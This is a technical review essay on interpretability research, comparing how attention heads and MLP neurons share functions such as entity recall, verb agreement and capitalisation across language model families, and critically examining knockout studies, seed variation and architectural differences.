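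To test whether induction heads activate the neuron, the team forced them to attend only to the first token, which nearly silences them. Silencing head 1 in layer 5 lowered the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. Silencing either of two other induction heads alone made no substantial difference, but silencing all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Silencing heads that are not induction heads had little effect.

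The neuron responds mostly to repetition and much less to which word comes next. When the team replaced the output of head 1 with its average over the repeated passages, which removes the details of any one word, the activation fell only to about 8. But adding the same average during the first copy had little effect, so this signal alone is not enough.

Most of the influence also seems indirect. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads make no strong direct contribution, and their direct contribution often has the opposite sign to their overall effect. A later head and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10 probably pass the signal on and reverse it. Comparing a head's output with a neuron's input vector, as Neo and colleagues did, would miss this link or get its sign wrong.

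### When no single head stands out

Some neurons may depend on attention without depending on any particular head. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found that about 1% of last-layer neurons in several Pythia and GPT-2 models had an exceptionally large effect on predicting rare tokens. To test whether certain heads serve these neurons, they zeroed heads in the last two layers.

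Removing one head changed the neurons' activations by 0.28 to 0.34, depending on the model. Removing a randomly chosen head had just as much effect, at 0.32 to 0.37. Removing all the heads in a layer lowered the activations by 45% to 50%. Liu and colleagues conclude that single heads have minimal effects and that the neurons combine information from many of them.

The numbers support only part of this. The paper defines a head's impact as the length of the change in the neurons' activations divided by their original length, so an impact of 0.3 is a change of almost a third, which is too large to call minimal. The formula also cannot produce a negative value, yet the paper's table gives the whole-layer results as −0.45 to −0.50, so the two sets of results may not be comparable. The comparison between heads is sounder. Heads chosen for their influence mattered no more than random ones, which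 is evidence against a dedicated head for rare tokens. The whole-layer result shows that the neurons depend on attention, but removing every head in a layer could disturb neurons unrelated to rare tokens just as much.

Knocking out one head at a time can miss a contribution that many heads share, just as it misses redundant heads. If eight heads each supply an eighth of a neuron's input, removing one reduces that input by only 12.5%, even though the eight together supply all of it. Weak effects from removing each head alone are therefore not enough evidence to assign a function to neurons.

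The models Liu and colleagues tested included Pythia-1b, where one head carries about two-thirds of the agreement signal. A single model can rely mainly on one head for one function and on no particular head for another.

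## Does the division repeat across model families?

Two model families can use the same kind of component for a function but need different numbers of it, or use it at different depths. For subject-verb agreement, both Gemma 2B and pythia-1b have a head that moves the subject's number and neurons that help turn it into a verb, but only pythia-1b has separate neurons for singular and plural verbs. The main head is in layer 13 in both models, but that is 88% of the way through pythia-1b's 16 layers and 78% of the way through Gemma 2B's 18.

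Most comparisons between families cover only neurons or only heads, so they can show whether the number and depth of those components repeat, but not whether neurons in one family do a job that heads do in another. None of the comparisons below measured the choice between a capital and a lowercase letter.

### One neuron per entity, in seven models

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that give a model access to what it knows about a person, place or thing. They tested seven models of similar size from five families: three Qwen models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B (an open reproduction of the first Llama). For each of 200 popular entities, they used prompts such as *The origin of Donald Trump* and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as $z$,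 its distance in standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, and ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

over the prompts about that entity. A neuron scores highly if the name activates it strongly and steadily. However, the team used only two prompts per entity, so a chance agreement between them can dominate the score. A neuron with $z$ values of 10 and 12 scores 121, while one with values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about 1,800. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the results for single entities unstable.

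They then suppressed the top neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor that fell from 1 to −3. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the neuron for Barack Obama lowered a recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. A factor of 0 is an ordinary knockout, but a factor of −3 also adds three times the neuron's usual output in reverse, which could push the model away from the right answer even if the model doesn't need the neuron. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression damaged recall of the neuron's own entity without making the model collapse.

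To test whether activating one neuron is enough to recover the answer, the team replaced the name in a question with *X*, gave *X* the average activity of an entity, and set the missing entity's neuron to the value it has when the name is present. They used the 109 questions for which Qwen2.5-7B had the right answer among its top five tokens when the name was present. Activating the missing entity's neuron brought the answer back into the top five in 63.3% of cases. Activating another entity's neuron did so in 1.8%, no more than the average activity alone. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated because the team tried nine strengths, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best one for each entity.

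The table shows how many of the 200 entities passed in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and in the other four families. The activation test here allowed up to five neurons per entity, but in Qwen2.5-7B only one of the entities that passed needed more than one neuron.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation | Share of the 200 that passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
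| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

OLMo differed from Qwen2.5 mainly in that fewer of its neurons passed the suppression test. Among those that did, activation worked about as often as in Qwen2.5 (62% compared with 57%). But suppressing a neuron in OLMo also harmed recall of the control entity, so its neurons look less specific. In Llama and Mistral, activation rarely worked, even for neurons that had passed the suppression test.

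Results also vary within the Qwen family. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 passed the suppression test. Qwen3-8B, a later generation, gave weaker results. Its test on Obama and Trump was noisy, so the team also reported one on London and Paris, which separated the two entities more cleanly. A finding about one Qwen generation may therefore not hold for others.

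The depth of these neurons also varies between model families. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six of 28 layers, and the other two Qwen models were similar. In the four other families, the neurons were generally deeper and more spread out.

#### Why Qwen2.5 might stand out

Yona and colleagues suggest that the composition of the training data might explain why the effect is clearest in Qwen2.5, and note that Qwen performs best in English and Chinese, according to its documentation. They did not test this explanation; doing so would require models that differ only in their training data.

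The search ranks neurons individually, so it may also favour models that concentrate information about an entity in one neuron. If Llama spreads the same information over ten neurons, suppressing the top one would have little effect. That would fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Both families would then rely on neurons, but on different numbers of them. The test would give the same weak result if Llama relied more on attention heads, and the team did not knock out any heads.

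Tokenisation could also matter, since heads have to assemble any name that is split into several tokens. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times the size of Mistral-7B's, yet five entities passed both tests in each model.

Some of the neurons may respond to a word rather than an entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, *Madrid* shares its top neuron with *Atlético de Madrid*, and *Japan* shares one with *Empire of Japan*. But the neuron for *New Mexico* is in layer 4, and the one for *Mexico* is in layer 1. Distinguishing the two at the token *Mexico* requires information from *New*, which only an attention head can move there. A single-neuron result can therefore depend on heads even in Qwen2.5-7B, the model where it is clearest.

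### How many neurons do different families use?

inneratom-ai compared overall neuron use in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. On each token, the test kept the most active neurons in each layer and zeroed the rest, and it measured how many neurons each model needed to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. (The limit comes from the result that Tigges and colleagues reported for one Qwen model.)

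In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The other three families of dense models, in which every token passes through all the neurons, followed the same pattern. The last column below is calculated from the smallest and largest model in each family, using the sizes in their names.

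| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 1.5-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |

The number of neurons needed rises by very different totals in Gemma and Granite, largely because the Gemma models span a wider range of sizes. The largest Gemma is 100 times the size of the smallest, while for Granite the ratio is only four. Per doubling of size, the gap between the families is much smaller, though it does not disappear. Size alone clearly doesn't determine how many neurons a model needs, since the 2B Granite model needs more than the 7B OLMo model.

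Szatkowski and colleagues found a similar trend in their accuracy tests of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The trend was less regular in some families, particularly Qwen, which they attribute to models that do not grow evenly in depth and width. The share also varied between tasks in the same model, and the larger Gemma models tolerated more zeroed activations after instruction tuning. Comparing the base model of one family with the chat model of another would therefore mix the effects of tuning with differences between families.

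Six of the 23 models are mixture-of-experts models, where a component called the router chooses which MLPs, or experts, process each token. Between two such Granite models, the number of neurons needed per token again rose with size, mostly because the larger one has more layers. The experts' neurons also looked unusually selective: their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. In the two models that inneratom-ai checked, much of this selectivity came from the router, because a neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens will look specialised whatever it computes. The neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm (k-means) grouped the same tokens.

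These counts don't show which neurons perform a particular function. Gemma 3 27B needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its general performance, but it might use six neurons for *an*, or sixty. Shilov and colleagues examined only Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers would have to run a similar search on other model families to find out whether a particular function takes more neurons in one family than in another.

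### Heads for reasoning in Llama, Qwen and Yi

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same search for attention heads on several model families, which no one has yet done for the *an* neurons. They used two models each from Llama, Qwen3 and Yi (from the Chinese company 01.AI). GPT-4o broke 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, and human annotators checked the result. Each smaller question had one of eight labels, such as retrieval (finding information in the text), mathematical calculation or inference.

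The team trained a classifier to predict the label from the outputs of all the heads while the model answered. They scored each head by its contribution to the classifier's decision, and for each function kept the heads above the point where the curve of ranked scores levels off. This method finds heads whose output differs between kinds of question, whether or not the model uses that difference, so the team also masked the selected heads, shrinking their output to almost nothing. They compared the effect with that of masking the same number of random heads. The last two columns show how often the model's answer to a retrieval question stayed close to its original answer.

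| Model | Retrieval heads | Mathematics heads | Inference heads | Answers kept, random heads masked | Answers kept, retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 118 (11.5%) | 59 (5.8%) | 139 (13.6%) | 85% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62 (9.2%) | 35 (5.2%) | 98 (14.6%) | 86% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 115 (10.0%) | 61 (5.3%) | 178 (15.5%) | 75% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94 (8.2%) | 99 (8.6%) | 109 (9.5%) | 85% | 65% |
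| Yi-1.5-9B | 134 (8.7%) | 167 (10.9%) | 173 (11.3%) | 79% | 22% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 90 (8.8%) | 67 (6.5%) | 146 (14.3%) | 69% | 15% |

For retrieval, a minority of heads has a large effect in all three families, and random heads have a much smaller one. The evidence is patchier for other functions. Masking the mathematics heads in Llama-3.2-3B left 80% of answers close to the original, more than the 70% after masking random heads. In Yi-1.5-6B, both figures were 44%.

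Both Qwen models kept more of their retrieval answers than any Llama or Yi model, which could be a real family difference. In a second test, the Qwen models also outperformed the Llama models. With their retrieval heads masked, the Qwen models still answered six or seven of 49 questions about a passage, and the Llama models answered none. But with only two models per family, a random ranking of the six would put two from the same family in the top two places one time in five.

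Ma and colleagues observe that the important heads form similar patterns in models of the same family, and attribute this to shared architecture and training data. They base the observation on heat maps and do not measure the similarity. The share of heads selected varies about as much within a family as between families. Averaged over the eight functions, it differs by 3.1 percentage points between two models of one family and by 2.8 points between models of different families. For logical reasoning, for example, it is 19.5% in Yi-1.5-6B and 8.7% in Yi-1.5-9B.

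The choice of method changes the count by far more. Ma and colleagues assigned 59 heads in Llama-3.1-8B to mathematics, and masking them lowered accuracy by 44 points on 100 GSM8K questions. Bair and colleagues lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 40 points by knocking out just five heads. Ma and colleagues also found mathematics heads more often in the higher layers, while the two heads that mattered most to Bair and colleagues are in the middle of the model. Researchers who used one of these methods on Llama and the other on Qwen would find a large difference between the families that came only from the methods.

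In the coding results of Bair and colleagues, every Qwen2.5 model lost far more than any Llama model, which is one of the most consistent splits between families so far. However, the losses are in percentage points, so a model that starts with a higher score can lose more.

### How much do models differ by chance?

A neural network starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Two models with the same architecture and data but different seeds can use different components for the same function. To show that model families differ, researchers have to find larger differences between families than between seeds.

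In 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* tested how often single neurons recur across seeds, using five GPT-2 models trained on the same data. For each neuron $i$ in one model, the researchers searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They computed

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho^{m}_{i,j} - \max_j \tilde\rho^{m}_{i,j}\right)$$

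where $\rho^{m}_{i,j}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$. The second term, $\tilde\rho$, is the same correlation after a random mixing of the neurons within each layer, which shows how good a match would arise without any correspondence between single neurons. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and the mixed ones 0.2, $\varrho_i$ is 0.6. The researchers counted a neuron as universal if the value exceeded 0.5. Only 1.23% of neurons qualified in GPT-2 Medium, 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

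They chose to vary the seed because it is probably the smallest change one can make, so larger changes should leave even fewer matches. If 96% to 99% of neurons have no close counterpart in a retrained copy of the same model, then failing to find a Llama neuron in Qwen is no evidence of a family difference. A function could still recur without a close neuron match, since one model might use two neurons where another uses one. The neurons that did match tended to lie at similar depths in the different models, so depth may repeat even where most individual neurons do not.

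The few neurons that recur seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which also compared five GPT-2 models, found that such neurons appear early in training and that over 80% remain universal from one stage to the next. Disabling them significantly raised the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the predictions. Detecting capitals is a plausible function for such a neuron, because every model trained on English text has to do it. The 2024 researchers sorted their matched neurons using several hundred automatic labels, including one for tokens written entirely in capitals.

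Large-scale structure may be more stable than single neurons. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by their scores across all the attention heads of a small model, and finds the same overall shape in four seeds. But the researchers examined only one of the four closely and could not explain the remaining differences.

#### When a capability appears

Chance also affects whether a small model learns a capability, and when. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten seeds of each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model saw a sequence ending in 9, then the same sequence without the final 9, and had to predict the 9. Some of the smallest models never learned this. All ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at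 different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The ability appeared abruptly between one saved copy of the model and the next. To find out what had changed, the team inserted the attention weights of individual heads from the later copy into the earlier one and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. A single head was not enough, but inserting the weights of the top heads together, up to 16, recovered most of the improvement. Repeating a sequence, for example, needed both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies.

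This shows that learning where to attend was the bottleneck. The team did not transfer the changes in neurons, so the result does not rule out a contribution from them. Sixteen heads is also a large set in a small model, since the 70-million-parameter Pythia has only 48.

If researchers compared one 70-million-parameter model from each of two families and found copying heads in only one, the other might still have acquired them with a different seed. The results suggest that this risk shrinks as models grow, so it is probably minor for a simple function in an eight-billion-parameter model. However, the components that carry the function may still differ between seeds. Across eight of the pythia-410m runs that Yao and colleagues analysed, the number of subject neurons for verb agreement varied almost tenfold, so a gap of that size between two families could come from the seeds alone.

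### What would a fair comparison need?

Similarity between model families is easier to establish than a difference. If the same kind of component performs a function in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the result holds despite differences in data, tokeniser, size and seed. If the component differs between families, any of those differences could be the cause, and researchers have to rule them out separately.

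Size is the easiest to match, though two models with eight billion parameters can still differ in the number of layers and of neurons per layer. Depth should be measured as a fraction of all the layers. The models should also be all base models or all chat models. Yona and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but the close match between Qwen2.5's own two versions suggests that this difference mattered little.

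Matching the training data is harder, because most developers do not publish it. A team could train small models from two families on the same text to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

Comparing model families requires the same prompts for every model, and each model has to handle them well when intact. Otherwise a knockout will seem to do less damage in a weaker model because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Each model also needs its own random control. In the typo experiments, for example, removing random heads destroyed accuracy in all three Llama models but barely affected the smallest Qwen model.

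Comparing how models handle capitals requires particular care with tokenisation, because a word such as *RUNNING* is two tokens in Llama 3 and one in Gemma 2. A fair test would use only words whose capitalised and lower-case forms are both single tokens in every model. A separate test could use split words to measure how much of the difference comes from the splitting.

Finally, the comparison needs several seeds per family. Suppose that knocking out the best 100 neurons removes 60% of the capitalisation margin in one family and 45% in another, and that results for different seeds within either family have a standard deviation of 15 points (all invented numbers). With one model from each family, the gap of 15 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 21 points that one would expect for the difference between two random seeds. With five seeds per family, the uncertainty in the difference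 between the two averages falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{5}+\frac{15^2}{5}} \approx 9.5 \text{ points}$$

so the gap is about 1.6 times its uncertainty, which is still inconclusive. With 20 seeds per family the uncertainty would be about 4.7 points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

Developers usually publish only one training run of a large model, so nobody else can measure how much results vary between runs of Llama, Gemma or Qwen at eight billion parameters. Small Pythia models have enough seeds to measure this variation within one family. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared nine seeds of Pythia-14M to check whether the heads that help the model distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words arise at similar times and places. A study of capitals could first measure this variation by knocking out neurons, heads and both in each seed, then compare Pythia with other families.

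## Which differences in architecture could change the division?

Pythia differs from the other main families in several ways at once.

| Feature | Pythia | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | plain | gated | gated | gated |
| Order within a layer | attention and MLP in parallel | attention, then MLP | attention, then MLP | attention, then MLP |
| Keys and values | separate for each head | shared by groups of heads | shared by groups of heads | shared by groups of heads |
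| Attention range | whole text | whole text | nearby tokens in most layers | whole text |

If a function needs more neurons in Pythia than in Llama, any of the first three features or the training data could be the reason. Nobody seems to have changed one of these features alone and measured how a function divides between neurons and heads. The formulas suggest which way each feature should shift the division, but a trained model may not match these predictions.

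### Gated neurons and the sign of an activation

A gated neuron can either add or subtract its output vector, so a function with two opposite outcomes, such as choosing between *We* and *we*, should need fewer gated neurons than plain ones. Verb agreement fits this prediction, since pythia-1b has separate neurons for singular and plural while Gemma 2B has one neuron for both, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

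Gating could also reduce the count by letting one neuron check two conditions. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and input vectors are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept, so the neuron responds strongly only when it detects two separate signs of that concept. In all 12 gated models they examined, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and Yi families, neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they detect, while neurons in the last layers tend to weaken it. This evidence comes from the weights alone, without knockouts.

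When a neuron's sign depends on context, the average effect of knocking it out can hide its function. Suppose a neuron adds 1.5 to the margin of *We* over *we* in ordinary prose and subtracts 1.5 in lower-case chat. Knocking it out lowers the margin in prose and raises it in chat, so the average change over an even mix of the two is zero. Reporting results separately for positive and negative activations would reveal the effect.

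Small negative values can matter too. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set only the negative inputs to the activation function to zero in 1% of each layer's neurons. They chose the neurons whose inputs on ordinary text had distributions least like a bell curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 143 neurons per layer, or 4,600 in all. Accuracy on two grammar tests dropped sharply in Llama and Mistral 7B, and less in Qwen3-8B.

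As a control, the team made the same change to the least unusual neurons. They had to change 20% to 50% of each layer to raise perplexity by the same amount. This mostly spared grammar and did more harm on other benchmarks. In Llama, the extra errors in predicting text fell mainly on function words and punctuation, not on nouns and verbs. The early layers were the most sensitive. Changing only the first four raised errors by 20% on words such as *ever*, which need a negation nearby.

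Smooth activation functions do not erase negative inputs, so those inputs can carry information. One neuron in Pythia-1.4B receives different negative inputs for *for* and *the*. If these were −0.5 and −3, GELU would turn them into about −0.15 and −0.004, while ReLU would turn both into zero. The same structure appears in Pythia's ungated neurons but not in OPT, an older Meta family that uses ReLU. The finding therefore concerns smooth activation functions rather than gating. Researchers studying gated models would still overlook a neuron's effect if they treated it as switched off when its gate is negative.

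The shape of the gate can also change how a model uses its neurons. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) describes models trained with a gate whose output rises to a peak and then falls, whereas SiLU's keeps rising. These models performed almost as well as SiLU models at both sizes tested. But suppressing large positive gate values in a trained SiLU model harmed it. Two models can evidently reach a similar loss while relying on different parts of their neurons' range, although the experiment did not cover particular functions.

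A direct test would be to train a plain and a gated model on the same data with the same number of weights, then count the neurons each needs for one function. A gated neuron has three weight vectors and a plain one has two, so 8,192 gated neurons have as many weights as 12,288 plain ones. If one gated neuron replaced two plain ones, the function would need half as many neurons but only a quarter fewer weights.

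### Parallel and sequential blocks

In Llama, the MLP block reads the stream after the attention block has added its output. In Pythia, both blocks read the same earlier state. Leaving out the rescaling, and writing $a$ for the attention block and $m$ for the MLP block, a layer computes

$$\text{sequential: } r + a(r) + m\big(r + a(r)\big), \qquad \text{parallel: } r + a(r) + m(r)$$

In a parallel model, a neuron cannot use information from a head in its own layer, so that information can only be used from the next layer on. A relay from head to neuron to head to neuron fits into two sequential layers but needs four parallel ones. Neurons that finish a job begun by a head should therefore sit at least one layer deeper in parallel models. In these models, functions with many such steps might also rely more on heads that directly affect the model's output.

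The agreement circuit in pythia-1b fits this constraint. Its main head is in layer 13, and the neurons that turn the signal into a verb are in layers 14 and 15. Early in training, the main head was in layer 15, the last layer, where no neuron could receive its output. The need for later neurons might explain why a head in an earlier layer took over, although the main head never changed in four of the ten pythia-410m runs.

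The extra layer may make little difference in a deep model. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) took a GPT-style model and suppressed the information attention brought in from other tokens, from a chosen layer onward. The later the suppression began, the less the predictions generally changed, so attention seems to bring in much of this information early enough for later neurons to use it.

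Researchers could partly test the prediction without training a model. In one layer of Llama, they could give the MLP block the residual stream from before attention, which imitates parallel wiring. If the model gets worse at agreement or capitalisation, neurons in that layer were using that layer's attention output. However, Llama was never trained to work this way, so only a pair of models, one trained with each design, would show how the two designs divide the functions.

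### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores the experts for each token and keeps the few that score highest. The layer then adds

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{chosen}} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

to the stream, where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its routing weight. Neurons in the other experts contribute nothing.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a function might need fewer neurons on any one prompt, because each expert handles a narrower range of tokens, but more across many prompts, because several experts may each have their own version of the function. Attention heads could also gain influence. The router reads the residual stream to choose experts, so a change in what a head writes there can replace the whole set of available neurons.

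In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones, using the sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues had applied to Pythia. They tested 58 properties of tokens, three of which concern capital letters: whether the token starts with one, contains one or consists entirely of them. Averaged over the properties, a probe using one neuron in the best expert often did nearly as well as a probe using 64. Single-neuron probes did worse in dense models. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion parameters per token, also outperformed the dense OLMo-7B from the same developer. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons more specialised.

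Two features of the comparison favour the experts. First, OLMoE has 1,048,576 expert neurons (16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each), while OLMo-7B has 352,256 neurons. The best of about three times as many candidates will tend to score higher even if the typical neuron is no more specialised. Second, the team tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens start with a capital, a classifier that always predicts "capital" gets an $F_1$ of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Unless the team rebalanced the samples, the router's sorting could account for part of the high scores. inneratom-ai likewise traced much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons to the router.

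Knocking out experts gives firmer evidence that a single one can matter. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests an expert in layer 6, chosen because the router gave it the most weight on a prompt ending in *The patient was diagnosed with a serious*. Zeroing that expert lowered the probability of *brain* from 15.6% to 3.9%. The largest KL divergence from removing any one expert was 0.468.

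The choice of prompt matters more in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. When Herbst and colleagues tested 30 OLMoE experts on prompts written for other experts in the same layer, the router left out the tested expert 80% of the time. Knocking out an expert has no effect on a prompt where the router didn't choose it, whatever the expert does on other prompts. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) reports that most neurons inside a chosen expert have negligible gate values, so not all of an expert's neurons take part even when the router chooses it.

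Researchers could measure how much heads act through the router by knocking out the same heads twice, once with the router selecting experts as usual and once with the experts fixed to those it selected before the knockout. Any extra damage in the first run would come from using different experts. Comparing the number of neurons per function would require a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same text.

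### Shared keys and values

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists Llama 3 among the models with grouped-query attention, in which the heads in each group share keys and values. DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 instead use latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one small vector per token.

Heads in a group can still attend to different tokens, because each has its own queries. But they all read the same value vector from a given token, and only their output matrices differ. The heads in a group may therefore learn similar functions. If so, each function would be spread across the heads in a group, and knocking out one head would underestimate what the group contributes. Training could equally make the queries and output matrices different enough to keep the heads independent. No one seems to have measured which happens.

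Published lists of important heads would allow a first check. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads picked at random from the same layer have a 3/31 chance, or about 10%, of belonging to the same group. If the important heads for a function share a group much more often than that, the group may be a better unit for knockouts than the head.

### How far back a head can attend

Most layers in Gemma 3 restrict attention to a window of recent tokens. This should not affect capitalization right after a full stop, but it could matter when the model has to follow the casing of a message from several thousand tokens ago. In that case, either heads in the few unrestricted layers will probably carry the information, or several local heads will pass it along in steps. To test this, researchers could move the message that sets the casing from just inside the window to just outside it and see which heads become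 necessary.

The way a model encodes position can limit attention too. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia all use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Some other models use ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty for distance, so that the attention weight is proportional to

$$e^{\,s_{ij} - m(i-j)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query matches the key, $i-j$ is the distance in tokens and $m$ is a slope that the developers fix for each head before training.

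Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, found that this weight eventually becomes too small for the computer to represent and turns into exactly zero, so the head receives nothing from that token. With match scores of zero, this happens at a distance of 124 tokens for BLOOM's steepest head, whose slope is about 0.71, and only after 22,358 tokens for its flattest. For a token at position 2,048 in a layer of 16 heads, 35.6% of the weights would be zero. Measurements in BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT closely matched the calculation.

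Rounding attention weights to zero seems harmless. At a slope of 0.71, the penalty multiplies the weight for a token 28 positions away by about two billionths, so the head is effectively local long before the weight becomes exactly zero. When Schröder and colleagues prevented the rounding in models with 148 million parameters, neither benchmark scores nor retrieval changed measurably over five seeds.

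ALiBi's slopes could still affect which heads perform a function. Only heads with flat slopes can easily fetch distant information, so the same few heads should take on long-range functions in every training run. With RoPE, any head could learn these functions. Training without steep slopes lowered the score for finding a fact in a long document from 0.65 to 0.46, but raised the score for recalling a stated password from 0.80 to 0.98. (Each score summarises accuracy over many distances, and 1 is perfect.) Schröder and colleagues also disabled heads and concluded that retrieval needs both heads with very steep slopes and heads with very flat ones. Shallower models retrieved less well, which suggests that several layers pass information in steps.

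A RoPE model otherwise identical to the ALiBi one scored only 0.29 on finding a fact, but stayed within about one point of it on three groups of general benchmarks. So changing the position scheme can change retrieval a lot while leaving other abilities about the same. Schröder and colleagues suspect that small models and short training favour ALiBi, so the gap may not hold at larger sizes. These matched models could be used to test long-range capitalisation. If the prediction is right, the heads that matter when the casing evidence is 1,500 tokens away should be the same across the ALiBi seeds and vary across the RoPE seeds.

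### Hybrids with few attention layers

Some models replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a fixed-size running summary from each token to the next, so attention is no longer the only way to move information between positions. The summary could record that a text uses no capitals, so recurrent layers might take over tracking casing style. A fixed-size summary is less suited to exact copying, which should remain with attention heads.

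In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested the second half of this prediction on two sizes of RecurrentGemma, in which roughly a third of the layers have attention, and on Jamba-Mini-1.6, in which one layer in eight does. The models had to find a sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text. With all attention heads switched off, all three models scored 0%, and repeating the whole text and question did not help.

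A small share of the heads could be enough for retrieval. When only the heads with the most concentrated attention were kept, retrieval was reportedly near perfect with about 15% of heads. This overstates the result for some of the models, since accuracy in RecurrentGemma-9B fell gradually from the first heads removed.

Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but their knockouts show only that attention is necessary. They did not knock out the recurrent layers, which may also be necessary. The intact RecurrentGemma-2B scored only 50.3% in one set of tests. Its attention heads cannot directly attend to a sentence more than 2,048 tokens back.

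Removing attention lowered Jamba's score on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, by 6.6 points, much less than it lowered retrieval. The MMLU score fell by about 42 points, nearly as much as retrieval, but by only six points when 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer were left on. The researchers suggest that harder questions, like those in MMLU, need retrieval. The loss on MMLU could also mean that attention does more than retrieve.

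The first half of the prediction remains untested. Researchers could measure the margin between a capital and a small letter in lower-case chats, first with the attention heads turned off and then with the recurrent layers turned off. If the model still followed the chat's lower-case style without attention, the recurrent layers would be performing a function that only heads can perform in an ordinary transformer.

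### Tokenisers

Tokenisation most directly affects how models process words in capitals, because attention heads have to gather the pieces of a split word such as *RUNNING*. A model whose tokeniser splits more words should depend more on its early heads, even if the rest of the design is the same.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokeniser (*TokSuite*). All have Llama's architecture with about a billion parameters outside the token tables, the same training data, and the same starting values wherever possible. On English text, the Llama 3.2 tokeniser uses 1.26 tokens per word and splits 20% of words. Qwen 3's is almost the same, at 1.28 tokens and 21%, while Gemma 2's uses 1.14 tokens and splits 11%. Text in capitals would probably widen the gap between Llama and Gemma.

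Altıntaş and colleagues tested robustness by changing the spelling or form of simple questions and measuring what share of its original accuracy each model lost. The model with the TokenMonster tokeniser lost 17% on average, while those with the Llama and Gemma tokenisers lost 26%. TokenMonster limits how many token sequences can represent the same word, including variants with different capitals or spaces. The team thinks this consistency explains the result, but the tokenisers also differ in other ways, and the TokenMonster model was less accurate on the original questions.

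The team measured only the models' answers and did not knock out any heads or neurons, but the results show that a tokeniser alone can change how a model handles altered spelling. A tokeniser could affect neurons just as directly. If it wrote every capital as a separate marker before a lower-case word, one neuron promoting that marker would be enough to choose a capital. With ordinary tokens, a neuron has to promote many capitalised tokens at once.

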